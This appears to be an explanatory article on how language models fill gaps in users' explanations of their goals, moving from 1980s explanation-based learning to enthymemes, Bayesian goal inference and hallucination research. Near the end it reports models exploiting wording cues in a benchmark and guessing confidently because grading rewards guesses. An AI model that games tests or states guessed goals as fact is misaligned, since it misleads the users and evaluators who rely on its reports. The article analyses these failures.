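# How language models fill gaps in human explanations of goals, and how wrong guesses can be detected

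## Explanations, background knowledge and confabulation

Goal inference is the step from what a person said or did to a claim about what that person wants. Suppose a user compares two versions of a memo and tells a language model, "I prefer draft B because it is shorter." The model records that the user wants to save readers' time. The user mentioned only the draft's length, and the model added the concern for readers. That guess is plausible but may be wrong, since the user may have a word limit to meet. If so, the model might act on its guess by adding a summary at the top of the memo, which would help busy readers but push the text over the limit.

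The user's remark is an explanation of a goal, meaning a statement of why someone wants or chose something. The thought about readers is a supplied premise, which the person did not state and the model adds so that the explanation supports a goal. Supplying premises is unavoidable because hardly anyone states all their reasons. The problem is confabulated gap-filling, in which a system supplies a premise without adequate evidence and then treats the premise, or the goal drawn from it, as known.

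Programs that fill gaps in explanations are much older than language models. In the 1980s, several research groups built systems that learned by generating explanations of examples and stored their background knowledge in a form that anyone could read.

### Explanation-based learning

Most machine learning of that period looked for features that many examples had in common, but explanation-based learning worked from a single example and a good deal of prior knowledge. Ellman (1987) introduces the idea in the survey *Explanation-Based Learning* with an example from the card game hearts. In the simplest version of the game, a player who takes a trick gets a penalty point for every heart in it. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player has led the eight of hearts, and the teacher plays the seven. The student works out that the teacher chose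 the seven because the teacher wants to lose this trick, high cards are dangerous to keep, and the seven is the highest heart that is certain to lose. That reasoning doesn't depend on the score or the teacher's other suits, so the student drops those details and keeps the general rule that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose.

The teacher never mentioned a goal, but the student got it from the rules of hearts, which define what every player is trying to achieve. No such rules define what people want when they choose between drafts of a memo.

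Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli's *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986) gave the method a general form with four inputs. The *goal concept* defines the category to learn and is unrelated to a person's goals. The *training example* is one member of that category. The *domain theory* is a set of rules and facts used to explain why the example belongs. The *operationality criterion* restricts the learned definition to terms the system can readily use. An "explanation" here is a proof that the example satisfies the goal concept.

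Their best-known example, taken from earlier work by Patrick Winston and colleagues, is about a cup. The system starts with a functional definition of a cup and has to turn it into one that a vision program could apply.

- **Goal concept:** *x* is a cup if *x* is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- **Training example:** an object, OBJ1, which belongs to Edgar, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a concavity that points upward.
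- **Domain theory:**
  - light(*x*) ∧ has-handle(*x*) → liftable(*x*)
  - has-flat-bottom(*x*) → stable(*x*)
  - has-upward-concavity(*x*) → open-vessel(*x*)
- **Operationality criterion:** the learned definition may mention only structural features, such as handles and flat bottoms.

The system first builds the proof. OBJ1 is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. It has a flat bottom, so it is stable. Its concavity points upward, so it is an open vessel. It therefore meets the definition of a cup. Neither Edgar nor the object's colour appears in the proof, so the system discards both as irrelevant.

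The system then generalises. It works backward from the goal concept through the same rules, a procedure that Mitchell and colleagues call goal regression, and collects the conditions under which every step would still hold. Here that amounts to replacing OBJ1 with a variable:

light(*x*) ∧ has-handle(*x*) ∧ has-flat-bottom(*x*) ∧ has-upward-concavity(*x*) → cup(*x*)

The rule gives a sufficient condition for being a cup but not a complete definition. It misses a conical styrofoam cup, for example, because that cup has no handle. Still, a single example has produced a general rule, and the proof shows exactly which background knowledge the rule depends on.

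### When the domain theory is wrong

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, show how the cup rule can fail. Winston's original program had used its stored knowledge of suitcases to conclude that things with handles are liftable. A cup with a suitcase handle looks like a small pail. It satisfies the rule, but nobody can comfortably hold it and drink from it, because the hand is in the way. DeJong and Mooney propose that a system which runs into this failure should go back through its earlier proof, which it must therefore have kept. There it would find that the hand is in the way because of the handle's position, which was chosen to satisfy "liftable". They knew of no existing system that made such repairs.

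Mitchell and colleagues list three ways a domain theory can be imperfect. An incomplete theory lacks the knowledge to finish a proof. For example, no economic theory can prove why a particular share doubled in a year. An intractable theory is complete but takes too much computation to use, as the rules of chess do for judging an opening move. An inconsistent theory allows contradictory conclusions. One of their own examples, a theory about whether a box can safely go on top of an end table, is inconsistent. It has a default rule that end tables weigh 5 units and another rule that computes weight from volume and density. The two rules can disagree when a table's volume and density are known. When those measurements are missing, the default stands in for the unknown weight, which is the most harmless form of gap-filling. The proof shows the default as a step, so a reader who knows that this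 table is made of balsa can object.

Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, found that list too coarse. They added plainly false rules to it and separated two kinds of incompleteness. In the first, missing knowledge stops the proof, so the gap is obvious. In the second, the theory lacks detail, so the system can reach a conclusion only by making assumptions, and different assumptions give conflicting proofs. In their example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second container. The theory does not specify which of the two boils first, so the system can explain the liquid as alcohol, water, or a mixture. The conflict between these explanations is a warning sign, and Rajamoney and DeJong suggest that the system respond with an experiment, such as testing what the liquid is. "Because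 it is shorter" is underspecified in the same way, since it leaves open facts on which the intended goal depends.

Some of these systems even supplied premises about what people want. GENESIS, a program from DeJong and Mooney's group at the University of Illinois, read short stories and worked out the plans behind them. In one, John abducts Mary, whose father Fred is a millionaire, and releases her when Fred pays $250,000. The story gives no reason for the payment. As Ellman describes it, GENESIS inferred that Fred wanted Mary to be safe more than he wanted to keep the money. It used a chain of general rules: a father is a parent, a parent has a positive relationship with the child, and people in positive relationships have certain priorities. GENESIS attached a pointer to each supporting link, showing which rule it came from.

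That rule about priorities is true of most fathers but not all, so applying it to Fred means guessing about an individual from a generalisation about people. We guess in the same way that someone who prefers a short memo is thinking of the readers. GENESIS had no extra information about Fred, and its advantage was that a sceptical reader could follow the pointer to the rule and ask whether it held in this case.

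### A language model in place of the domain theory

Mitchell and colleagues said that for most real-world learning tasks, it is unrealistic to assume that the learner starts with a theory strong enough to prove anything. Before a program could interpret a remark about draft B, someone would have had to write rules by hand about memos, readers, deadlines, word limits and office politics.

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, largely removes that obstacle. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) gives the large amount of knowledge stored in models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as one reason they might be able to learn from explanations in ordinary language. A current model will offer a sensible reading of almost any remark about almost any choice, which is far more than three rules about cups could cover.

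A language model's background knowledge is harder to inspect than explicit rules. Ellman points out that when a program states its background knowledge as explicit rules, experts can judge those rules before the program processes any examples. Assumptions built into a program's internal representation are harder to evaluate, and in practice one has to test them against examples. The same is true of a language model's knowledge, because there is no list of the rules it will apply to a remark about a memo. The model outputs a goal, perhaps with some reasons, but no proof.

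Winston's cup program, ANALOGY, had no general rules. It worked from a library of annotated cases, such as a brick that is stable because of its flat bottom and a suitcase that is liftable because it is light and has a handle. Mitchell and colleagues observe that it could therefore construct a plausible explanation but not a proof, and that it generalised anyway, on the tacit assumption that a general rule lay behind each case. Unlike a recorded goal such as "the user wants to save readers' time", the rule it learned ends with a list of exceptions. The rule, which Ellman reproduces, is that the object is a cup *unless* it turns out not to be stable, liftable, graspable or an open vessel.

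A language model also gives weaker warning signs than a rule-based system. A rule-based system gets stuck when its theory has a gap, and it can produce several rival proofs when the theory has too little detail. A language model given the remark about draft B will usually return one fluent sentence, whether its grounds are strong or weak, and that sentence doesn't show how many other goals would have fitted equally well.

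A language model can be asked to write out the rules. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for questions such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. The model writes an explanation for each option as a series of if-then steps, then translates them into Prolog, a programming language for logic. One of the resulting rules, that a dysfunctional pancreas leads to reduced insulin production, resembles those in a domain theory from 1986. But in 1986 the conclusion followed from rules that already existed, whereas here the model writes the rules on request for the case at hand, and they may not reflect what actually produced its answer.

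### Three meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian neurologist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with severe memory loss, many of them heavy drinkers, who gave detailed accounts of things that had never happened. They believed what they said and had no intent to deceive. The term later came to cover false reasons as well as false memories. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right half. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. Although the speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, he explained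 at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

That answer has the same structure as the draft B example. The patient had to explain a choice without access to the real reason, so he used common knowledge about chickens to come up with a plausible one. The comparison should not be taken further, because a language model has neither a damaged memory nor a split brain, and the patient was explaining his own choice while the model is explaining someone else's.

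Writers on language models use "confabulation" in at least three ways. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, applies it broadly to false content that a system states with confidence, roughly as a synonym for "hallucination". *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) uses it more narrowly for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the same question gets a different answer when nothing relevant has changed. This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained the mistake. It suits the paper's method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

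Confabulated gap-filling differs from the other two meanings because it depends on evidence. The model treats a premise as known without adequate support for it. The three meanings overlap but are not equivalent, as a few versions of the memo case show.

| What happens | False output (NIST) | Arbitrary error (Farquhar and colleagues) | Confabulated gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly records "save readers' time" every time | Yes | No | Yes |
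| The model records a different wrong goal on each run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model guesses "save readers' time" and happens to be right | No | No | Yes |
| The user says it is for the readers, which is untrue, and the model believes it | Yes | No | No |

The lucky guess belongs in the last column because the model had no better grounds for it than for a wrong guess, and the same way of guessing will fail with other users. The consistent mistake matters because a test that looks for disagreement between runs can miss it.

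Gap-filling about goals also differs from ordinary factual hallucination because it is harder to check. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, anyone can correct it with an atlas, but no reference work records why this user prefers draft B. Looking things up can even make a wrong guess seem better supported. A search would readily confirm that short memos take less time to read, but not that this user had readers in mind. Some supplied premises can be looked up, such as a guess that the memo has a 500-word limit, but a model can get every such fact right and still attribute to the user a goal that the user does not have. Detecting that error takes evidence about the person: what they said, what else they have chosen, and what they answer when asked.

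## What an explanation leaves out, and why several goals fit it

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" is one, because the speaker doesn't bother to add that getting wet is unpleasant. "I prefer draft B because it is shorter" works the same way, except that the user leaves both the connecting premise and the goal unsaid:

stated reason + supplied premise → goal

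An explanation, the premises someone supplies for it and the goal they yield together make a completion.

People leave premises out mainly to save effort. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) connects this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give more information than the conversation requires. An explanation that omits a word limit is sufficient for a colleague who already knows about the limit, but not for a language model that has never seen it.

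Even writing meant to persuade strangers leaves much unstated. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write out the premises of 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources. On average, about 41% of the premises it listed did not appear in the text. This figure is only a rough guide because it depends on what the model counted as a missing premise. The arguments averaged 270 words, and a one-line remark to an assistant probably leaves out a larger share.

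### Three goals for one remark

Suppose draft B is 480 words long and still makes one point twice. The model offers the user three ways to finish it: add a 60-word summary at the top, leave the text alone, or replace the repeated point with new detail, which would bring the memo to 520 words. Each of three goals that fit the user's remark leads to a different choice.

| Goal | Supplied premise | What the user would choose |
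|---|---|---|
| G1: save readers' time | Busy people will read the memo, and the user wants to spare them effort | Add the summary, so that readers can stop there |
| G2: meet a 500-word limit | The memo may not exceed 500 words, and draft A does | Leave the text at 480 words |
| G3: remove repetition | Draft A is longer because it repeats itself, and repetition bothers the user | Replace the repeated point with new detail |

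A user with any of these goals could truthfully have made the remark. Checking whether the argument is valid doesn't help to choose between them either. Pastor and Oostdijk recall an old objection to treating enthymemes as incomplete proofs: anyone can make any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if the stated reason is true, then so is the conclusion". Adding "If the user prefers draft B because it is shorter, then the user wants to save readers' time" makes the argument valid, but so does adding the same sentence with "save printer ink" at the end. A premise can therefore be sufficient for the conclusion without being the one the speaker had in mind.

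### What the wording can add

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what a listener can learn from the remark:

P(goal | explanation) ∝ P(explanation | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the user says anything. P(explanation | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would explain the choice in these words. Multiplying the two for each goal and dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the probability of the goal once the listener has heard the explanation.

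Suppose the priors are 0.6 for G1 and 0.2 each for G2 and G3, and that a person with any of these goals has a 0.5 chance of saying "because it is shorter". Multiplying each prior by 0.5 gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and dividing these by their total, 0.50, gives the original priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The remark rules out goals that a shorter text would not serve, such as covering the subject in more depth, but it does not help distinguish between these three. A model that then records "the user wants to save readers' time" is presenting its prior belief about people who write memos as something it learned from this user.

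What the user leaves out can also be evidence. People with a word limit to meet might usually mention it, in which case the likelihood of their saying only "because it is shorter" is 0.1. The products become 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10, and the probability of G2 falls to about 0.05. But if the user thinks the model already knows about the limit, "because it is shorter" is what someone with G2 would say. If the likelihood of that explanation under G2 is 0.9, the probability of G2 rises to 0.31.

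| Goal | Prior | Equal likelihoods | People usually mention a limit (0.5, 0.1, 0.5) | User assumes the model knows the limit (0.5, 0.9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: save readers' time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| G2: meet the limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| G3: remove repetition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The same words are evidence against a word limit in one column and for it in the next, because the columns are based on different assumptions about how people talk, and in particular about what this user believes the model knows. Even with the right assumption, the best guess in the table has a 29% chance of being wrong.

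### Recovering missing premises

Nobody seems to have measured these likelihoods for explanations of goals. The nearest evidence comes from research in which people and programs try to recover the premises that writers left out in public debates.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built a test from pairs of opposed premises. They call the missing premise a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for whatever justifies the step from a reason to a claim. Their material came from reader comments on New York Times debates. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. Crowdworkers had to explain how the same reason could support the opposite claim, that declawing should be legal. One explanation was that most house cats don't face enemies. Workers then changed that sentence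 as little as possible, to "most house cats face enemies", so that it became a warrant for the original claim.

The dataset has 1,970 items, each with a reason, a claim and two opposed warrants. The workers could not make every reason support the opposite claim, and the researchers dropped the reasons where this failed. The dataset therefore shows that many real reasons can support either side of a debate, but not that all of them can.

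The task is to pick the warrant that fits the claim. In a survey of 173 people, the average score was 79.8%, and people with extensive training in reasoning or logic averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made no clear difference. The task is easier than goal inference in one respect, because it supplies the claim. Anyone who reads that declawing should be illegal can see which sentence about house cats is needed. Without that claim, the reason is compatible with either sentence. A user who explains why they chose a draft gives only the reason, so the listener has to work out the premise and the goal together.

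Early language models seemed to do almost as well as people. BERT, which Google released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that it was using clues in the wording. Across the dataset, the word "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and picking that warrant gave the right answer 61% of the time. They then trained BERT on the warrants without the reason or the claim, which left no argument to understand, and it still reached 71%. When they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every verbal clue pointed equally to both answers, BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to chance.

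Newer models score higher. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 92.6% after Ryu and colleagues trained it first on their reconstructed arguments and then on this task. With training on the task alone, it scored 91.7%. Training on the original items also teaches a model their verbal clues, so a high score is good evidence of comprehension only if the test balances those clues out. Two other small models with no training on the task scored about 70% and 72%, below the average for untrained people.

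### Whether people agree on what is missing

Readers do not reliably supply the same missing premise, so a model cannot simply aim for the one they would agree on. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) asked three annotators to write the premises connecting the claims in each of 500 pairs. The annotators wrote 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per pair on average, and their answers shared only about 32% of their words. In one pair, the premises had to lead from a comment that marijuana brings on paranoia and would lead to a third world war to the claim that legalising it causes crime. One annotator used six premises, including that paranoia causes war and that aggression is a crime, while another wrote a single sentence saying that irrational paranoia can lead to crime.

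Word overlap understates agreement, since two people can express the same premise differently. But the annotators also disagreed about whether there was a gap to fill. One rejected 14.5% of the pairs as not matching, while another rejected only 1.2%.

Boltužić and Šnajder also sorted 50 of the premises by hand, and judged 62% to be widely accepted truths and 38% to be acceptable only to supporters of the claim. General knowledge can supply the widely accepted premises, but supplying the others requires knowing something about the person.

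Most other datasets give little direct information about agreement on the premise itself. Habernal and colleagues report agreement on earlier steps, such as which side a comment takes, but not on the warrants that workers wrote. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) had annotators write simple sentences to connect parts of 112 short arguments. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, it compared those sentences by similarity of meaning instead of using a standard agreement score.

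Pastor and Oostdijk tried to make the task more disciplined by requiring annotators to name a recognised pattern of argument before filling a gap. The annotators read 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. For example, a tweet saying that someone should go to jail for mandating a useless vaccine fits the pattern "this action is wrong, this person did it, so this person deserves condemnation", and the missing premise is that the action is wrong. Agreement on a two-way classification of the tweets was still only moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

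They kept the disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the full spread of annotators' answers detected enthymemes better than models trained only on the majority answer, and the gain was largest on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most. This is a reason to keep several readings of an explanation open when people would disagree about what it means.

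### Plausible premises and true ones

Programs can also write the missing premise themselves. In *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021) trained the language model BART to explain how one event in a short story led to another. Their best system also used a second program to guess the intention of the person involved. Crowdworkers judged 56% to 66% of its premises plausible, depending on the dataset, compared with 38% to 50% without these guesses.

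A plausible premise can still differ from the one a person would have given. One argument was that states need special schools for the deaf because deaf students need more specialised education. The human-written premise was that parents can't always enrol their children in a private school for the deaf. The system's premise was that existing schools don't serve deaf students well. Both support the conclusion, but they suggest different remedies. Money for private school fees would address the first problem, while the second would call for better teaching in ordinary schools. Current models write far better than BART, but a higher plausibility score would not show which premise the writer meant.

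A model can also write premises both for and against the same argument. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) prompted DeepSeek v3.2 for premises that would help an argument and for others that would leave it unsupported or contradict it, then translated them all into logical formulas that software could check. A model's ability to write a premise that supports a goal is therefore weak evidence that the person has that goal.

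Testing whether a program has found the right premise requires knowing what that premise was. For *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted sentences that were central to the argument from essays by learners of English, which left 17,762 arguments with a known missing piece. From an argument about smoking bans in restaurants, for instance, they removed the statement that smoking is unhealthy. But people who explain their choices tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and the deleted sentences are a poor sample of such omissions because the students had thought them worth writing.

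Usually, nobody has asked the writer of a naturally incomplete argument which premises they left out. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that their annotators could supply sensible premises but that the study could not recover the ones the author held. Agreement between annotators does not solve this, because ten of them might all assume the user has busy readers in mind when the user is thinking of a word limit.

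### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a complete record of a person's behaviour doesn't determine their preferences by itself. A model therefore can't fully make up for an incomplete explanation by observing what people do.

They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy, π. The observer wants to explain it with two things. A reward function, *R*, says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, stands for the way the person turns those values into action, including every bias and mistake. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

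*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because there is always some planner that turns it into that behaviour. A user who always chooses the shorter draft may like short drafts and choose well. The user would behave the same way if they liked long drafts and got every choice backwards, or if they didn't care about drafts and picked the shorter one out of habit. Watching more choices cannot help, because the observer already knows what the user would choose every time.

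The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both, so that the person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, adds almost nothing to the program. An account in which the person has no preferences and just acts this way is among the shortest, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account takes a longer program because it must also specify the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for wine or chocolate.

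These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The paper's arguments about the complexity of human judgement support its conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones, but do not prove it.

People still manage to read each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. For example, a chess champion playing for a large prize is surely trying to win, but might be trying to lose when playing a small child. The moves alone don't show which assumption to use, but almost anyone who knows the setting would choose the right one.

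Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the result formally covers explanations too. If a planner can include lying, joking or being wrong about oneself, "because it is shorter" is compatible with any goal. In practice, listeners exclude most of these possibilities by assuming that people are usually sincere and have some idea why they chose. Human writing is full of such assumptions, so a model that has learned from it is unlikely to conclude that the user actually prefers long memos. In the Bayesian calculation, the likelihoods represent these assumptions. The likelihood of 0.1 for G2 was a normative assumption about how a sensible person with a word limit would talk.

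Telling G1, G2 and G3 apart is easier than the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The three goals are hard to tell apart because the remark is short, even if the user is perfectly rational and honest. If the user chooses competently, their pick among the three revisions will show which goal is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity would remain after any number of such choices unless the observer assumed something about the user's competence.

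### When the stated reason is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's descriptions of how they decide are too unstable to supply the missing assumption, since even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their values. Psychologists had already raised a more basic doubt about whether people know why they choose things.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

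Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked why they made a choice often answer from a common-sense theory of what would make someone choose that way, rather than from observing the cause. In several of the studies they discuss, outsiders who only read about the situation predicted much the same reasons as the participants gave.

Similarly, the user might prefer draft B of the memo because of its friendlier opening, notice that it is also shorter, and give its length as the reason. A model could then supply the premise that the user would endorse and still record a goal that had nothing to do with the choice. The user's agreement would be weak evidence for that goal, because the user and the model would both be relying on the same common sense about memos.

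Critics accepted that people sometimes misreport their reasons but disputed how far the finding extends. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the experiments asked people to detect an influence that only a comparison between groups could reveal, which a shopper who sees one row of stockings cannot make. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they were attending to, especially if they do so immediately, and that errors arise mostly when they are asked about information they never attended to.

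By that standard, some explanations of a preference for draft B deserve more trust than others. A user who has just checked the word count against a limit can probably report that reason correctly, but one who only felt that draft B read better is more likely to come up with a reason when asked. In experiments on choice blindness, some people even defended choices they had not made. A model given only "because it is shorter" can't tell these users apart, so it should allow for the chance that the reason is wrong. If one in five stated reasons played no part in the choice, the probability that the user chose draft B to save readers' time would fall from 0.71 to at most 0.57, unless that goal also guided the choice in a way the user didn't mention.

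## How a language model supplies the missing premise

A language model would be nearly useless if it added nothing to what people told it. A user who asks for a shorter version of draft B doesn't say that it should keep the same facts and still be a memo, because anyone would know that. A model that stopped to ask about each such point would make more work for the user than it saved. People rely on the same kind of guessing when they talk to each other.

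### The case for filling gaps

Human writing can give a model the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot come from behaviour alone. Novels, advice columns and news reports describe both what people did and what they were trying to achieve, so a model absorbs many of those assumptions by learning to predict such text.

One informal test gave a version of the chess example to GPT-3, a model from 2020. When the prompt described Garry Kasparov making a weak move against the Deep Blue computer with $700,000 at stake, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When the prompt described the same move in a game against his young daughter, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. The second answer is weak evidence because the prompt had already said that he was trying to encourage her. In a more demanding block-building task, other models made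 the inference the context called for 89% to 98% of the time.

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, deliberately relies on gap-filling. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how Claude should behave and that the company uses in training. According to Fortune (2026), the company had previously trained Claude to follow simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Anthropic now also explains its reasons, because it wants Claude to apply broad principles in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it wants Claude to understand the considerations so thoroughly that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". In the terms of explanation-based learning, the company supplies part of the domain theory and leaves the model to work out new cases.

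The reason given for a set of preferences can affect how a model generalizes from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents explaining cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the second's to an attachment to American culture. Both copies then trained on the same chat transcripts expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

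A liking for cream cheese is as ambiguous as a liking for draft B, and what each model learned from it depended on the reason behind it. But the researchers supplied that reason, in a whole body of documents rather than a passing remark. The experiment therefore supports giving models reasons, but doesn't show that a model would find the right reason on its own.

Claude's own training provides similar evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic concludes in its summary of the work that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Reasons don't close every gap, however. Anthropic tested models on scenarios that forced a trade-off between values and found that when two principles in a specification conflict and the document gives no clear guidance, models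 resolve the conflict in different ways.

### Inferences from the wording

Pragmatic inference means working out what speakers mean from the words they chose and the ones they could have used instead. Someone who asks for "some gold rings" almost certainly wants more than one, since they could have said "a gold ring". In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) asked 14 models whether a user who made such a request wanted one object or several. Eleven chose "several" every time, and the other three were small models.

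The wording also changes what models infer about a person's purpose. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models score, from 0 to 1, how much a user was seeking validation. The average score for plain trivia questions was 0.16. It rose to 0.57 when the user added a correct guess ("I think the answer is...") and to 0.49 when the guess was wrong. The question was the same in each case, so the added words must account for the difference.

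These results are good evidence that wording is one cause of the premises models supply. It is less clear whether models also draw sound conclusions from what a user left out. Choi and colleagues gave the models both readings of "some" to choose from, but a model reading the remark about draft B has to come up with the possibility of a word limit itself before it can infer anything from the user not mentioning one.

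### Typical cases

When the wording leaves much unclear, a model can rely on what it knows about who usually says such things. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen-7B, another small model, a question about the application deadline for MPhil programmes in Hong Kong. It returned three possible users: a student or someone helping one (probability 0.6), an educational adviser (0.3), and someone with a general interest (0.1). The question mentions none of these people, so they come from the model's knowledge of who tends to ask about deadlines, which serves as the prior in Bayes' rule.

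This looks like the method of ANALOGY, the program that reasoned about cups from remembered bricks and suitcases. For a language model, this account is partly conjecture, since nobody has traced the guess about the student back to particular training texts. The idea that models guess goals from group stereotypes is also partly conjecture. Researchers have studied how models infer users' age and gender, and a model that has inferred a user's age could easily guess a goal it associates with that age. Showing that this happened would require a test that changed only the cue to the user's group and kept the user's explanation the same.

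More background knowledge doesn't always bring models closer to the expected answer. In another of Choi and colleagues' tests, models had to say whether the government would prefer a taxpayer to pay the higher or the lower of two rates. Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters chose the expected answer, the higher rate, 73% of the time, but the 72-billion version chose it only 4% of the time. The written reasoning for choosing the lower rate included premises about tax avoidance and economic growth, and sometimes the Laffer curve, the idea that very high tax rates can reduce revenue. Each premise is reasonable economics, but together they led to a goal that few people would read into a tax law.

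### The form of the task

A language model supplies some premises because the task asks for them. Cheng and colleagues instructed models to infer their "top three possible mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability. The format did not let a model answer that the message revealed nothing about the user. One user asked which animal's head the Hindu deity Ganesha has, and added, "I think the answer is Lion but I'm really not sure." Llama-8B assigned a probability of 0.6 to the user being a mythology enthusiast who was knowledgeable about the subject.

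In a different format in the same study, models could give a low score, and they gave plain trivia questions an average of 0.03 for seeking emotional support. This suggests that a memory system with a compulsory field for "user's goal" will collect more guesses than one that accepts "unknown". The comparison doesn't establish this, because the questions also differed between the two formats. A proper test would keep the question the same and vary whether the model could leave the field blank.

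Genre probably matters too. Models often described people asking for personal advice as "seeking validation", while their descriptions of general chatbot users more often mentioned creative writing. Part of that difference may be accurate, since people write to advice forums for different reasons than they use a chatbot. Memos are also a genre, and their stereotypical reader is in a hurry.

### Training that rewards a guess

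This explains where a model's guesses come from, but not why the model states them as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this in two parts, one for each stage of training.

Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training data. The paper proves that this leads to errors even when the data contain none. The proof turns a text generator into a judge: take any statement, and count it as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A generator that rarely produced errors would make a good judge, so wherever judging is hard, generating must go wrong too. The paper expresses this as

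error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible but false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays are a clear case. Every person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and no pattern helps a judge tell them apart. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

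Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. In one example of such guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

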